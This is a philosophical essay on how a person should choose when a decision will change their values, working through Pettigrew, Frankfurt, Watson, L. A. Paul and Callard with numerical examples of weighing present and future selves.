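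Aneri is probably in this position. If police work makes her value conformity much more, it may well also make her admire people who value it, and she would be pleased to have become one. Frankfurt's willing addict is an extreme case, if we suppose that the drug caused both his craving and his delight in having it.

We could look for a third-order preference to decide between the second-order ones. In Pettigrew's example, a man who wishes he liked Handel more than a television talent show might hate himself for this snobbery and want to be at peace with his tastes. But third-order preferences can change too, and then we would need a fourth-order preference. Pettigrew thinks preferences above the third order are a little far-fetched, so a person who keeps appealing to higher-order preferences may run out of them before reaching an answer.

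The opposite pattern is also possible. A childless person might wish they wanted children, and then, as a parent, wish they had preferred to remain childless. They should adopt according to their current second-order preferences, but not according to those they would have afterwards. Pettigrew concludes that the rule is at best incomplete.

Appealing to second-order preferences does give an answer when those preferences stay the same. After a year of evenings with Gail, Giang may well still think her balance is the right one. His wish to be more frivolous would then be the same before and after the change. Only his first-order preferences would have changed, so his is the kind of case that second-order preferences should settle if they should settle any.

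### Why should the second-order preference win?

Pettigrew's second objection is that preferences about preferences may not settle even that. He compares Giang's conflict to a conflict between beliefs. Suppose I believe that the temperature is below 15°C but don't believe that it is below 30°C. I could resolve the conflict by giving up the first belief, adopting the second, or doing both. Similarly, Giang could try to become more frivolous, stop wishing that he were, or revise both attitudes until they fit. Pettigrew sees no principled reason to keep the second-order preference fixed and change the other.

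If Jeffrey's treatment is right, Pettigrew may concede too much when he says that the two kinds of preference fail to cohere. The smoker in the table could prefer smoking and prefer to want something else without inconsistency. Giang may also have no inconsistency to resolve. He could stay serious, keep wishing he were less so, and treat that wish as one consideration among others.

Gary Watson had made a similar objection to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975). Watson argued that a second-order volition is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. A person could be a wanton about their second-order desires, not caring which of them won, and the same could happen at every higher order.

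Frankfurt had tried to answer the regress problem. When a person commits themselves decisively to one of their desires, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and there is no further question to ask. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on their work doesn't need to check whether they want to want to want it. Watson replied that this either stops the regress arbitrarily or makes commitment what matters. In the second case, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and second-order desires have no special role.

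Watson's own explanation relies on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees no value in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would put forward, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as what makes a life good and defensible. People usually first ask what is most worth doing, and only then want the matching desires to prevail. The unwilling addict sides with his wish to refrain because he thinks refraining is better.

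This explanation fits Giang. He wants to be more like Gail because he thinks she has the balance right, which suggests that he already sees some value in frivolity. If so, his second-order preference matters because it reveals a judgement that his everyday choices don't express, and Pettigrew is slightly wrong to say he doesn't value frivolity at all.

Watson's account also explains why a second-order preference can deserve less respect than the desire it is directed against. He describes people who were raised to be averse to divorce and still are, although they no longer see any justification for staying married, and others who think sexual pleasure is worth pursuing despite a puritan education. Someone in the second group might wish not to want sex, and that wish could be left over from childhood while the desire fits what they now believe. Pettigrew's wish to prefer Handel could have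 a similar source.

Frankfurt mentions in passing that some people are moved by nastiness when they want to be kind, and others by kindness when they intend to be nasty. Almost everyone would side with the second-order preference in the first case and against it in the second. This suggests that when we side with the unwilling addict's wish to refrain, we may be relying more on our opinion of addiction than on his second-order preference.

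But Watson's distinction doesn't settle what Aneri should do. In a cool moment, she might sincerely defend self-direction today and conformity ten years from now. Watson says that a person can reject one set of ends only from the standpoint of another, and that nobody can step outside all of their standpoints. He was concerned with conflicts between what people value and what moves them at a given time, whereas each of Aneri's two sets of values would move her to act when she held it.

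### What is left for second-order preferences to do?

A defender could reply that forming a second-order preference at least makes people examine what they want, and they may discover problems they had missed. Pettigrew accepts this for irrational preferences. Someone who reflects may notice that their preferences run in a cycle and correct them, as many participants did in the experiments on revising choices. But he can't make sense of the claim that reflection improves preferences that are already rational. Any move towards frivolity is a loss by Giang's old values and a gain by his new ones.

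This is persuasive about changes in what a person fundamentally values, but less so about the ordinary case in which someone has rational preferences and hasn't thought through what they involve. Giang might realise that he has never asked what his seriousness is for. If he found that he wanted above all to understand other people, he could conclude from his old values that he should laugh with them more often.

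*Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that second-order preferences matter only for actions that change or maintain a person's preferences. On this view, they don't trump first-order preferences, and they have no bearing on actions aimed at ordinary ends. Suppose Giang wishes he were more frivolous. If telling one joke at dinner tonight won't change him, the wish is irrelevant to whether he should tell it. But it is relevant to whether he should see Gail every week, because those evenings would change his preferences.

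This division explains why the wish seems to count in Giang's case without being decisive. But most of these decisions have both kinds of effect. Adopting a child changes a person's preferences, and it also takes up their evenings for many years. We can say which of their preferences bears on which effect, but we still have to decide how much each effect matters.

### What would a person want if they knew more?

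Perhaps a considered preference has authority because of the thinking behind it. We could then ignore whether it is about other preferences and ask what the person would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without mistakes. Parfit's deliberative version of the present-aim view uses a test like this, and full-information theories use one to define what is good for a person.

In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by picturing the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, and counting the desire as rational if it survived. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. A man who wants to be a barrister because he imagines giving speeches every day might lose the desire after picturing the paperwork often enough.

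In the 1980s, Peter Railton asked what a person's fully informed self would want their ordinary self to want, rather than what the informed self would want for itself. The answers can differ because a fully informed tourist would have no use for a map, while the ordinary tourist still needs one. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable and longs for a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

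In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for all of humanity, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), as a goal for a powerful AI system. The system would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished they were. The condition about who people wish they were makes second-order preferences part of the ideal. If nothing shows that these preferences should take priority in Giang's case, we also need a reason to let them shape his extrapolated self.

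In *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, a student imagines a planet where the ground is dangerous and the inhabitants have wings and can barely walk, but love walking and hate flying. The student asks whether it would be wrong to rewire them to love flying. A commenter suggests consulting the inhabitants' preferences about their own preferences, by asking whether they would approve of the change if they knew what life would be like afterwards. The student wonders why the inhabitants' opinion in the short time before the change should matter more than their long enjoyment after it.

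The commenter then raised a harder case, in which someone's heroin addiction could be removed completely, with no physical or mental withdrawal. By the addict's current values, the change would be a loss, because heroin has made them care very little about the future. Yet the commenter thought the cure was obviously good for them. The commenter proposed taking the addict's current utility function, removing its biases, including the extreme discounting of the future, and using as much computing power as possible to work out the consequences. If the cure counted as a gain under the corrected function, the commenter would be comfortable going ahead.

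A numerical example shows how much depends on the correction. Suppose staying addicted is worth 10 today and 1 on each later day, while the cure makes every day worth 3, including today. If the addict counts each day half as much as the one before, the later days together count as much as today, and addiction beats the cure by 11 to 6. If each day instead counts 99% as much as the one before, the later days together count 99 times as much as today, and the cure wins by 300 to 109.

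The computing power makes no difference, because an addict who discounts by half each day and calculates perfectly still gets 11 to 6. The verdict changes only if we remove the discounting, and to justify that we have to treat it as a mistake. But a person could know exactly how they will feel next year and still care little about it. The commenter pointed out that heroin causes the discounting, but if a cause outside a person's control disqualified a desire, we would have to disqualify a parent's love too. Most of us think the addict is wrong to neglect next year, and I agree, but that is a judgement about what deserves their concern, and we made it before consulting the ideal addict.

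The student replied that none of these questions had an answer without a way to decide which utility function was better, and couldn't see how such a way could exist. The commenter asked what "better" was supposed to mean.

### Can anyone be fully informed?

David Sobel argued in 1994 that the fully informed self may not be possible. To compare two lives properly, a person seems to need to know what each is like from the inside, which a description can't always convey. But what some lives are like depends on not knowing about others. Someone raised in a closed religious community may find their life satisfying partly because they have never known a different one, and an observer with memories of a hundred other lives won't experience it as they do. Sobel considered having the observer forget each life before living the next, then recover all the memories together at the end. But it is unclear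 why someone overwhelmed by all these memories would be good at comparing them.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that full information would change the person who received it. What someone notices and appreciates depends on their character, and perhaps no single character could appreciate everything that a person's possible lives offer. Someone who became able to do so might be so different from their original self that it is hard to see why the original self should take their advice.

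Aneri's case shows why this matters for changing values. To be fully informed about police work, she would have to know what it is like to find satisfaction in following orders, and she may be able to know this only by coming to value conformity as an officer does. Even with all the facts about both lives, she could still not know which values to use to compare the two careers. If she goes back to her present values, she may regard the officer's contentment as real but rather sad. If she keeps the officer's, she may think that her younger self worried needlessly.

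Supporters of these theories can require less than full information. Lonnie needs to learn only one fact about milk, and learning it doesn't make him a very different person. In cases like his, almost any improvement in his knowledge leads to the same advice. But his wish to feel better stays the same throughout, so these cases don't involve a choice between present and future values.

### Choosing an idealisation

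Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) takes these worries further. Even if some idealised version of a person could exist and would have authority, there are many ways to construct one. We could give the person more facts, intelligence or time, and vary the order in which they have new experiences. Carlsmith argues that different idealisations may lead to different values, and that a person can't choose between them without relying on values they already have.

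Imagine two idealised versions of Giang. One spends a year among Gail's friends and then thinks hard about how to live. The other first studies the world's suffering in detail and meets Gail afterwards. By the end, both know the same facts and neither has reasoned badly. But the first might come to see laughter as one of the best things in life, while the second might find it hard to sit through. Each would advise Giang to reflect the way they did.

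Yudkowsky proposes to handle this by extrapolating people's wishes in the way they themselves would want. Giang could then choose the idealisation he now finds most trustworthy. This seems reasonable, and most people do it informally when they decide whose advice to take or which books to read before a major decision. But he would be choosing with his present values, including his admiration for Gail, and a later Giang might have chosen differently. We could ask which procedure an idealised Giang would choose, but only after deciding how to idealise him.

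When several reasonable ways of idealising a person's preferences lead to the same advice, the person has good grounds for following it, even without a way to rank them. If Giang would value friendship more after any honest reflection, he doesn't need to know which kind of reflection is best. The addict's case is less clear than it first seemed, because whether an idealisation favours the cure depends on whether it treats caring so little about next year as a mistake. Someone who thinks that some values are objectively correct can call that a mistake without relying on what any version of the addict would want.

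## When is a change of values a gain in knowledge?

If some things are better than others whatever anyone thinks, people can be wrong about what is valuable, and a change of values can correct a mistake. New parents often say that holding their baby for the first time taught them how much family matters. Pettigrew considers a view that treats every change of values like this. On this view, each outcome has an objective utility, and a person's own utilities are estimates of it. He calls its supporters objectivists and names the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood as defending a similar view.

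### Utilities as estimates

An objectivist who isn't sure which utility function is correct can weight each candidate by its probability:

utility of an outcome = Σ P(function i is correct) × (score of the outcome by function i)

In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, then lost all interest in music and committed herself to particle physics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a life in music is really worth either 10 or 2. When Blandine was 80% sure of the higher figure, she valued that life at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Her desire weakened because her belief changed. She is now only 10% sure of the higher figure, so she values the same life at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

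In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues that rational people choose the option with the greatest expected goodness, which may not be the option most likely to be best. Suppose Blandine thinks music is slightly more likely than physics to be the better life. She also thinks that music, if it is better, would be only a little better, while physics, if it is better, would be far better. She should then choose physics. Wedgwood concludes that once we know how much goodness a person expects from each option, we don't need to mention their preferences.

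If he is right, Blandine has to choose between her present and future beliefs about what is good, which seems easier than choosing between present and future desires. People who will know more about the weather by this evening act on what they believe now, after allowing for what they expect to learn, without wondering whether to follow their present or future selves.

### The Reflection Principle

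In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present degrees of belief to equal their present expectation of their future ones. Suppose you are certain that tomorrow you will be either 60% or 70% confident of rain on Saturday, and you think the two equally likely. You should then be 65% confident today. The rationale is that your later self will have all the information you have now and perhaps more.

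Pettigrew combines this with an Independence Principle, which requires people to treat the state of the world as having no bearing on which values are correct. For example, learning that it will rain on Saturday shouldn't change anyone's view of whether health matters more than education. He then proves that if a person satisfies both principles, the following holds for every option:

present value = Σ P(holding later beliefs i) × (value of the option by later beliefs i)

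The proof starts from the present value, which multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of each utility function. Independence allows us to replace that product with the probability that both are true. By Reflection, this equals the average of the probabilities that the later selves would give. We can then split each later probability back into a product and collect the terms, which leaves the average of the later evaluations. (The split also requires every later self to satisfy Independence, an assumption that Pettigrew leaves out of the theorem.)

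Independence can fail in ordinary cases. For example, whether most retired soldiers think their careers were worthwhile is a fact about the world and also evidence about the value of a military career.

### Effie's decision

Pettigrew illustrates the theorem with Effie, who is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. Enlisting is worth either 9 or 1, and she thinks the two equally likely. Civilian life is worth 5 in either case. She knows that by 30 she will have a strong opinion about soldiering, that it is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and that her decision won't affect which it is.

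| Effie's beliefs | Enlist | Stay a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Now, 50% sure that enlisting is worth 9 | 5 | 5 |
| At 30, if she is 90% sure that it is worth 9 | 8.2 | 5 |
| At 30, if she is 90% sure that it is worth 1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Average of the two later selves | 5 | 5 |

The 8.2 is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1, and the 1.8 is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1. Effie is indifferent today, and the average of her later evaluations is also a tie, so she doesn't have to choose between her present and future values.

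We can extend the example by letting her postpone the decision until she is 30. She would then enlist if she had come to value it at 8.2 and otherwise remain a civilian, so waiting would be worth 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6. That is 1.6 more than either choice is worth today. But she gains this only if her later opinion is better informed. If it came from a passing mood, enlisting would still be worth 5 on average whatever she had come to feel, and she would gain nothing by waiting.

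### Changes that aren't evidence

Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know from experience that in ten minutes they will be very confident that they are floating in outer space. The Reflection Principle implies that they should already be very confident of it. Pettigrew uses this example to reject the principle as a universal rule, and less exotic examples also count against it. A nurse may know that her career will seem pointless by the end of a night shift, but that gives her no reason to think it pointless at the start. A man who expects a sect to convert him, or his colleagues to wear him down, should not adopt their opinions in advance.

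An obvious repair is to apply the principle only when a person knows that their later beliefs will be rational and rationally formed. Pettigrew calls this the Weak Reflection Principle and tests it on Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He can't reverse the decision once he opts in. He wants to give the money away now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave it to his children. Pettigrew thinks we naturally regard the later preference as an irrational drift, so Fernando should act on his present beliefs and opt in.

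Fernando's partner, Franklin, is a harder case. He can support health charities, educational charities or neither. He currently ranks health first and education second, but expects to reverse that order by retirement. He thinks both rankings are reasonable, and so is the change from one to the other. The Weak Reflection Principle implies that he should put education first now, but his current ranking doesn't seem to be a mistake.

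Ordinary beliefs can also change reasonably without a gain in knowledge. Suppose the evidence supports any confidence between 44% and 47% that the stock market will crash. An analyst who starts at 45% and drifts up to 46% over two hours, without learning anything, has been reasonable throughout. But she is no better informed at 46% than she was at 45%, so she had no duty to start at 46%.

What should replace these rules? Pettigrew's answer is to treat a later opinion as evidence and ask how well it indicates the truth. He borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec, in which ten people reason about the same evidence in different ways. On every question, nine agree and are right, and one is wrong, but nobody can predict who it will be. You conclude that some claim is true, so you are 90% confident of it. You then ask another person at random, who disagrees. There are two ways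 this could have happened:

- You are right (90%) and you picked the only person who is wrong (1 in 9), for a total of 10%.
- You are wrong (10%) and everyone else disagrees with you, also for a total of 10%.

The two possibilities are equally likely, so your confidence should fall to 50%. If the other person had agreed, you would know that you were in the majority and could be certain. The same calculation would apply if the other nine people were your own later selves. Learning a later opinion can therefore make a person compromise, defer or become surer than either self was alone. In each case, the person acts on their present beliefs after taking the later ones into account.

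Pettigrew argues that the later selves can't complain about this, because they all want to believe the truth, and the present self has used their opinions to pursue that shared aim. But if values aren't beliefs, a later self can complain. Someone who decides for a group by his own values hasn't treated the others fairly just because he knows what they want.

### Telling learning from change in advance

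One test, which follows from the Reflection Principle, is that a person can't expect learning to move their beliefs in one direction on average. Someone who knows that an engineer's report will convince them a bridge is unsafe should stay off the bridge now. A small change in one direction can still be likely if a large change in the other is possible. For instance, someone who is 50% confident might have a 90% chance of rising to 55% and a 10% chance of falling to 5%, which averages 50%.

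Effie passes this test because she doesn't know which way her opinion will move. Aneri fails it because she expects police work to make her value conformity more. If she thinks officers understand the value of conformity better than she does, she should value it more now, whichever job she takes. If she doesn't, she has no reason to treat her later opinion as a discovery. She can't consistently keep her present values and also regard the predicted change as learning, but the test doesn't show which of the two she should give up.

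A second test is whether the process would have produced the new opinion even if it were false. Police training would probably make Aneri more conformist regardless of how much conformity matters, and living in a commune of artists might have made her less so. Exhaustion makes a nurse's career look pointless whether or not it is. But parents also fail this test to some extent, because most of them would have become attached to whichever child they had. Their experience may also teach them something, such as how much a small child depends on them, so a single change can include both learning and attachment.

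Both tests are harder to apply to values than to engineering. We can check an engineer's record by seeing whether her bridges stay up, but we can check Fernando's record as a judge of value only by using somebody's values, and his two selves would assess it differently. The retired Fernando might say that he had finally understood what he owed his children. Pettigrew calls this change irrational, but he appeals only to our natural reaction, which people who put family first may not share.

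In *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, a 2014 blog post, Pettigrew compares two people who can predict how their values will change. One is a liberal who expects to become illiberal about immigration and can choose now which policy the country will have in 20 years. The other loves Disney water parks and can pay £100 to join a 20-year waiting list, but expects to have lost interest by then. Pettigrew thinks the liberal should choose a liberal policy and the water park enthusiast should keep the £100, because the liberal regards the later opinion as wrong, whereas a taste for water parks can't be right or wrong. This seems right, but it suggests that people judge whether a change is an error partly by what they will come to believe, not only by what will cause the change.

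### Are there enough facts about value?

The water park also illustrates Pettigrew's main objection to objectivism. He accepts that some things are objectively worse than others. For example, the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But the theorem covers every case only if there are also facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity, whether physics is better than playing in a band, and exactly how much better. He finds it extremely implausible that so many facts of this kind exist.

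Wedgwood's version is less exposed to this objection, because he allows that goodness sometimes gives only a partial ranking. In an example he takes from John Broome, neither a career in the army nor one in the church is better, but they aren't equally good. If they were, an extra $500 in army pay would make the army better than the church, and it doesn't seem to. But if Aneri's two careers are like this, there is no fact for her to discover about which is better, so a later preference for police work would be a change of values but not a gain in knowledge.

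An objectivist could also say that some things are good for a person because that person cares about them. Kirwin notes in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* that many realists about value hold this kind of mixed view. She discusses Mark Schroeder's example of Ronnie, who has a reason to go to a party because he loves dancing, and Bradley, who hates dancing. The mixed view doesn't require a fact about whether dancing is better than staying at home for everyone. But if Ronnie stops loving dancing, he hasn't corrected a mistake, because the value of dancing for him has changed too. Similarly, it may be a fact that police work would be good for Aneri if she loved conformity, but that doesn't settle whether she should become someone who loves it.

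Timothy Williamson defends a realist account of value in *Good as Usual* (2025). In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane objects that a person could know which option has some evaluative property and still have to decide whether to be guided by it. He also suggests that people may not need knowledge about value to settle what to do. An objectivist might reply that nobody can sincerely judge a life to be better, all things considered, and see no reason to choose it. If Clarke-Doane is right, even Effie would still have a decision to make after learning what the army was worth.

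### Experiences that people can't value beforehand

Effie could at least put numbers on the possible values of army life. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't do this for some experiences. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, she describes experiences that teach people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a child. In *Transformative Choice* (2015), Paul argues that someone who doesn't know what being a parent is like can't rationally decide to become one based on what they think it would be like.

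Pettigrew (2017) explains in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* that Paul's argument threatens expected utility theory only as a guide to deliberation. If we just want to know whether a person chose the right option, their reasoning doesn't matter, even if they took an umbrella because Mary Poppins would have. But a person who wants to calculate the expected utility of adopting a child needs to know the utility of life as a parent, and Paul argues that they can't know it.

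The standard reply is to treat the unknown utility like any other uncertainty and estimate it from other people's reports. Pettigrew supposes that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. For someone who is sure that their application would succeed, adopting is then worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

and they should apply only if they rate remaining childless lower than that. The person still doesn't know what being a parent is like, but the calculation needs only how much they would value it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* includes a simple example from Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa. Everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys what they see but can't describe it. It is reasonable to look, even with no idea of what is inside.

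Other critics deny that the ignorance is so complete. People who have helped to raise a much younger sibling know something about parenthood, as do people who have gone without sleep or money. Amy Kind thinks someone with a good imagination can build on the experience of babysitting to imagine having a child. Paul responds that a person who already knows enough about the experience won't find it transformative. This protects her claim, but it may then cover fewer decisions. Her case is strongest for experiences such as gaining a new sense, where people have little to build on.

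Paul also objects that a person who relies on statistics isn't really making the decision for themselves. Pettigrew replies that he would consult other parents because their reports are evidence about his own utilities, which is different from copying society's moral opinions when he can't make up his mind. His reply seems right as far as it goes, since asking friends whether they would enjoy a film doesn't alienate people from their choices. Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, reports another reply, from several authors, that the unknown values often don't affect how the options rank. For example, Rachel McKinnon argues that someone whose present life is bad enough can rationally choose a gender transition without knowing what it will be like. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, adds that defenders of decision theory have neglected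 the risks of regret, a change in values and becoming someone one now finds morally objectionable. An average such as −0.8 doesn't show how widely the possible results vary.

Sarah Moss makes a different objection to the use of reports. She argues that a degree of belief can give someone a reason to act only if it counts as knowledge, and that statistics often don't provide this knowledge because a person belongs to many groups. Suppose that among adoptive parents, 30% value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 10% at −12, which gives adopting an expected value of 3.6. Suppose also that figures for another group the person belongs to give adopting an expected value below 0. Someone who can't rule out either set of figures, and who rates remaining childless at 0, doesn't know whether adopting has the higher expected value. Under a permissive rule, an option is acceptable if it is best by at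 least one of the estimates, so the person may choose either. Under a strict rule, an option must be best by both estimates, so neither option is acceptable.

Pettigrew answers that this problem isn't special to transformative experiences. A doctor whose treatment cured 98% of patients in a trial can't rule out that her own patient belongs to a group with worse results. Moss could reply that the doctor still knows a cure is very likely, which may be enough to justify the treatment, whereas the prospective parent doesn't even know whether the average is positive. Moss's objection gives the parent a good reason to look for reports from people in similar circumstances.

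Better reports would not solve the problem of changing values. A mother who rates her life at 10 is using the values she acquired by becoming a mother. If she acquired them by learning what matters, her rating is evidence of how good that life is. If her values merely changed, her rating is evidence only of how a prospective parent would come to rate that life, and the prospective parent must still decide how much that later rating should count.

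### Aspiring to a value

In *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard argues that people often work their way towards a new value over months or years, whereas Paul's cases can make the change look sudden. According to Thomason's review of the book, Callard points out that people who become parents have usually imagined parenthood, read about it and spent time with children first. The decision to go ahead is one step in this process. A review in The Philosophers' Magazine contrasts her account with work on big decisions, which assumes that once a person decides to change, the rest follows by itself.

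In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that people can act on a value before they fully grasp it. Her best-known example is a student who doesn't yet love classical music but takes a class to learn to appreciate it. The student may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Chocolate isn't her whole reason for listening, because she could buy some and stay at home. But she can't yet fully appreciate the music either, or she wouldn't need the class. Callard calls reasons like hers proleptic, meaning that they appeal partly to what the person cares about now and partly to the value she hopes to grasp better.

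This account fits Giang, who can't yet see why anyone values frivolity but thinks Gail has the balance right and wants to be more like her. It doesn't fit Aneri, who would come to value conformity without trying to. An aspirant treats their present values as incomplete, much as an objectivist does, but doesn't need to list candidate utility functions and assign each a probability. They can begin with a vague sense that there is something to learn and revise their view as they go.

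Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, accepts that Callard has identified a real phenomenon but finds her explanation baffling. He complains that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually without wanting to engage in them. A real music student may like some of what she hears and want to hear more, which is an ordinary reason to take a class. If so, many aspirants can justify each step by what they already enjoy or are curious about, without needing a special kind of reason.

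Aspirants also can't be sure that they are learning. A music student may hear more in each symphony, which is some evidence that she had been missing something in the music. But a recruit to a sect can also start with a vague attraction, work hard at the lessons and feel that the teachings make more sense every week. The student can check some of her progress, for example by testing whether she now recognises a theme when it returns in another key. But this test doesn't show that hearing such things is worth years of her life, and the class may have changed her judgement about that too.

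## Can past, present and future values be weighed together?

If a person's values change without them learning anything, they can't settle a decision by asking which of their selves knows more. Pettigrew proposes that they decide as if they were acting for a group made up of their past, present and future selves. In a 2021 blog post, Pettigrew describes the present self as holding the power to decide for a while and then passing it to the next self. The present self is like someone choosing a restaurant for six friends, who shouldn't just pick their own favourite but doesn't have to ignore it either.

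The picture isn't new, as he says himself. He finds versions of it in Hume and, on some readings, in the Buddhist doctrine that there is no unchanging self. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, note that economists who study the well-being of inconsistent people commonly model one person as several selves, and ask which self has authority. Pettigrew's answer is that they share it. He gives each self a weight of zero or more, makes the weights add up to 1, and tells the person to choose the option with the highest value:

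value of an option = Σ P(state, given the option) × (α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ)

Each U is the utility that one self gives to the outcome in that state, and each α is that self's weight. The sum in brackets is the person's aggregate utility. The probabilities are the person's current ones, because the person can already take account of other selves' beliefs when forming them. Which selves belong to the group can depend on the choice, since there will be an Aneri who thinks like a police officer only if Aneri joins the police.

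### Aneri's choice as an average

Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves, gives her present self a weight of α and gives her later self the rest. Then

police work = 3α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 7α

conservation work = 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5

and she should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71. With equal weights, police work wins by 6.5 to 5. With an α of 0.8 it scores only 4.4, and she should take the conservation job. Adding her past selves wouldn't change the form of the answer. They rate the jobs as she does now, so what matters is whether the officer's weight is above 2/7.

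A career contains many later selves, however. If Aneri works for 30 years and counts each year as one self, she might give her present self ten times the weight of any later one. That sounds like a strong preference for the present, but it leaves her present self with only 10/40 of the total, and police work wins by 8.25 to 5. To choose conservation, she would have to give her present self more than 75 times the weight of each later year. (This assumes that she becomes a convinced conformist as soon as she joins.)

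This threshold matches the earlier one, where Aneri added her later satisfaction with a weight of w and police work won if w was above 0.4. Dividing both scores, 3 + 10w and 5 + 5w, by 1 + w keeps their order and turns them into weighted averages, with α = 1/(1 + w). When w is 0.4, α is 1/1.4, or 5/7.

So the two proposals can lead to the same choices, but they differ about where the weight comes from. In the earlier calculation, w measured how much Aneri now cares about her later satisfaction. If she didn't care at all, w was 0 and she had made no mistake. Pettigrew thinks she owes the officer some consideration because her decision will affect the officer's life, and he compares this obligation to a moral duty.

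The arithmetic also changes if she weights her later selves differently. Suppose she feels closer to the conservation officer, who will share her values, and sets w at 1 for that self and 0.5 for the police officer. Adding gives conservation work 10 and police work 8. Averaging gives them 10/2 = 5 and 8/1.5 = 5.33, so police work wins. If we lower every utility by 5, the sums become 0 and 0.5, and their order reverses, although we have only moved the zero of the scale. The averages become 0 and 0.33 and keep their order. To average, we therefore need a common scale for the two selves, but we don't need to know which lives have a value of exactly zero.

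### Putting two selves on one scale

All of this assumes that the officer's 10 and the present Aneri's 5 are on the same scale. The philosopher R. A. Briggs questioned in 2015 whether one person's utilities at different times are comparable at all. Economists have long faced the same problem when comparing different people's utilities, and Pettigrew reviews their solutions.

The simplest way to put utilities on a common scale is to give everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew imagines Michael, who keeps thinking of worse tortures. Suppose lemon ice cream scores 0.5 for him, halfway between the worst and best outcomes he has thought of. He then thinks of an outcome as far below the old worst as the old worst is below the best. He still likes ice cream exactly as much as before, but its score rises to 0.75. If he had instead thought of an outcome equally far above the old best,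 the score would have fallen to 0.25.

The rule also leaves out what made Aneri's choice difficult, the greater strength of the officer's attachment. If the two jobs were the only outcomes, her present self would rate police work at 0 and conservation at 1, and the officer would do the reverse. Police work would then score 1 − α and conservation 1, so conservation would win whenever her present self had any weight.

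The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people's utilities by asking one person to imagine being each of them. Aneri might ask whether she would rather be her present self in the conservation job or her later self in the police. This works only if she can imagine being the police officer, and the selves that are hardest to imagine are often the ones that make a decision difficult.

Another solution is to find something that both selves value equally. Aneri will presumably like chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much after joining the police as before, so we might use those two outcomes to put both selves' utilities on a common scale. But the outcome in which the officer eats chocolate ice cream is also one in which she is a police officer, and she values that more than she used to. Only the difference in value between having chocolate and having vanilla stays the same.

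That gap fixes the size of the units but not the zero point. We could lower all the officer's utilities by 8, so that she rated police work at 2 and conservation at −7. The gap between them would still be 9, but police work could never score more than 3, and Aneri should never join. If a group has the same members whatever it decides, lowering one member's utilities doesn't matter, because it lowers every option's score by the same amount. But the officer belongs to the group only if Aneri joins the police, so lowering her utilities lowers only the score for joining.

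Pettigrew's own answer, the matching intervals solution, is to compare a change in someone's values over time with a gap between their values at one time. Suppose Aneri now rates police work at 3, the conservation job at 5 and running a nature reserve at 12. If her rating of police work rises by as much as the present gap of 7 between the reserve and the conservation job, then as an officer, she rates police work at 3 + 7 = 10. If her rating of conservation work falls by as much as the present gap of 4 between that job and one she rates at 1, then as an officer, she rates it at 5 − 4 = 1. Two such judgements fix both the units and the zero of her future scale relative to her present one. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect people to make these comparisons.

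A retired officer could probably say whether her attitude to police work had changed a lot or a little. Aneri has to decide before the change, so she needs to rely on what officers tell her. Pettigrew has shown how to measure the difference between two selves if there is one, but the method also won't persuade someone who shares Briggs's doubts. Measuring an increase from 3 to 10 already involves comparing two selves, so a sceptic who thinks such comparisons are meaningless will reject this one too.

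### Why an average?

There are other ways to combine ratings, such as taking the highest or the median. Pettigrew argues for weighted averages on the principle that a compromise shouldn't be further than necessary from the views of the people it is for.

Suppose Aneri joins the police. Her present self rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5, but as an officer she rates them at 10 and 1. We might try to please both selves by giving each job the higher of its two ratings, 10 for police work and 5 for conservation. If we plot each pair of ratings as a point on a graph, this compromise is 7 units from her present ratings and 4 from her later ones. A weighted average, with a quarter of the weight on her present ratings and three quarters on her later ones, gives 8.25 and 2. This is closer to both, at about 6 units from her present ratings and 2 from her later ones.

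A theorem that Pettigrew traces to Bruno de Finetti generalises the point. Any compromise that isn't a weighted average can be changed to bring it closer to every member of the group, whereas any change to a weighted average moves it further from at least one member.

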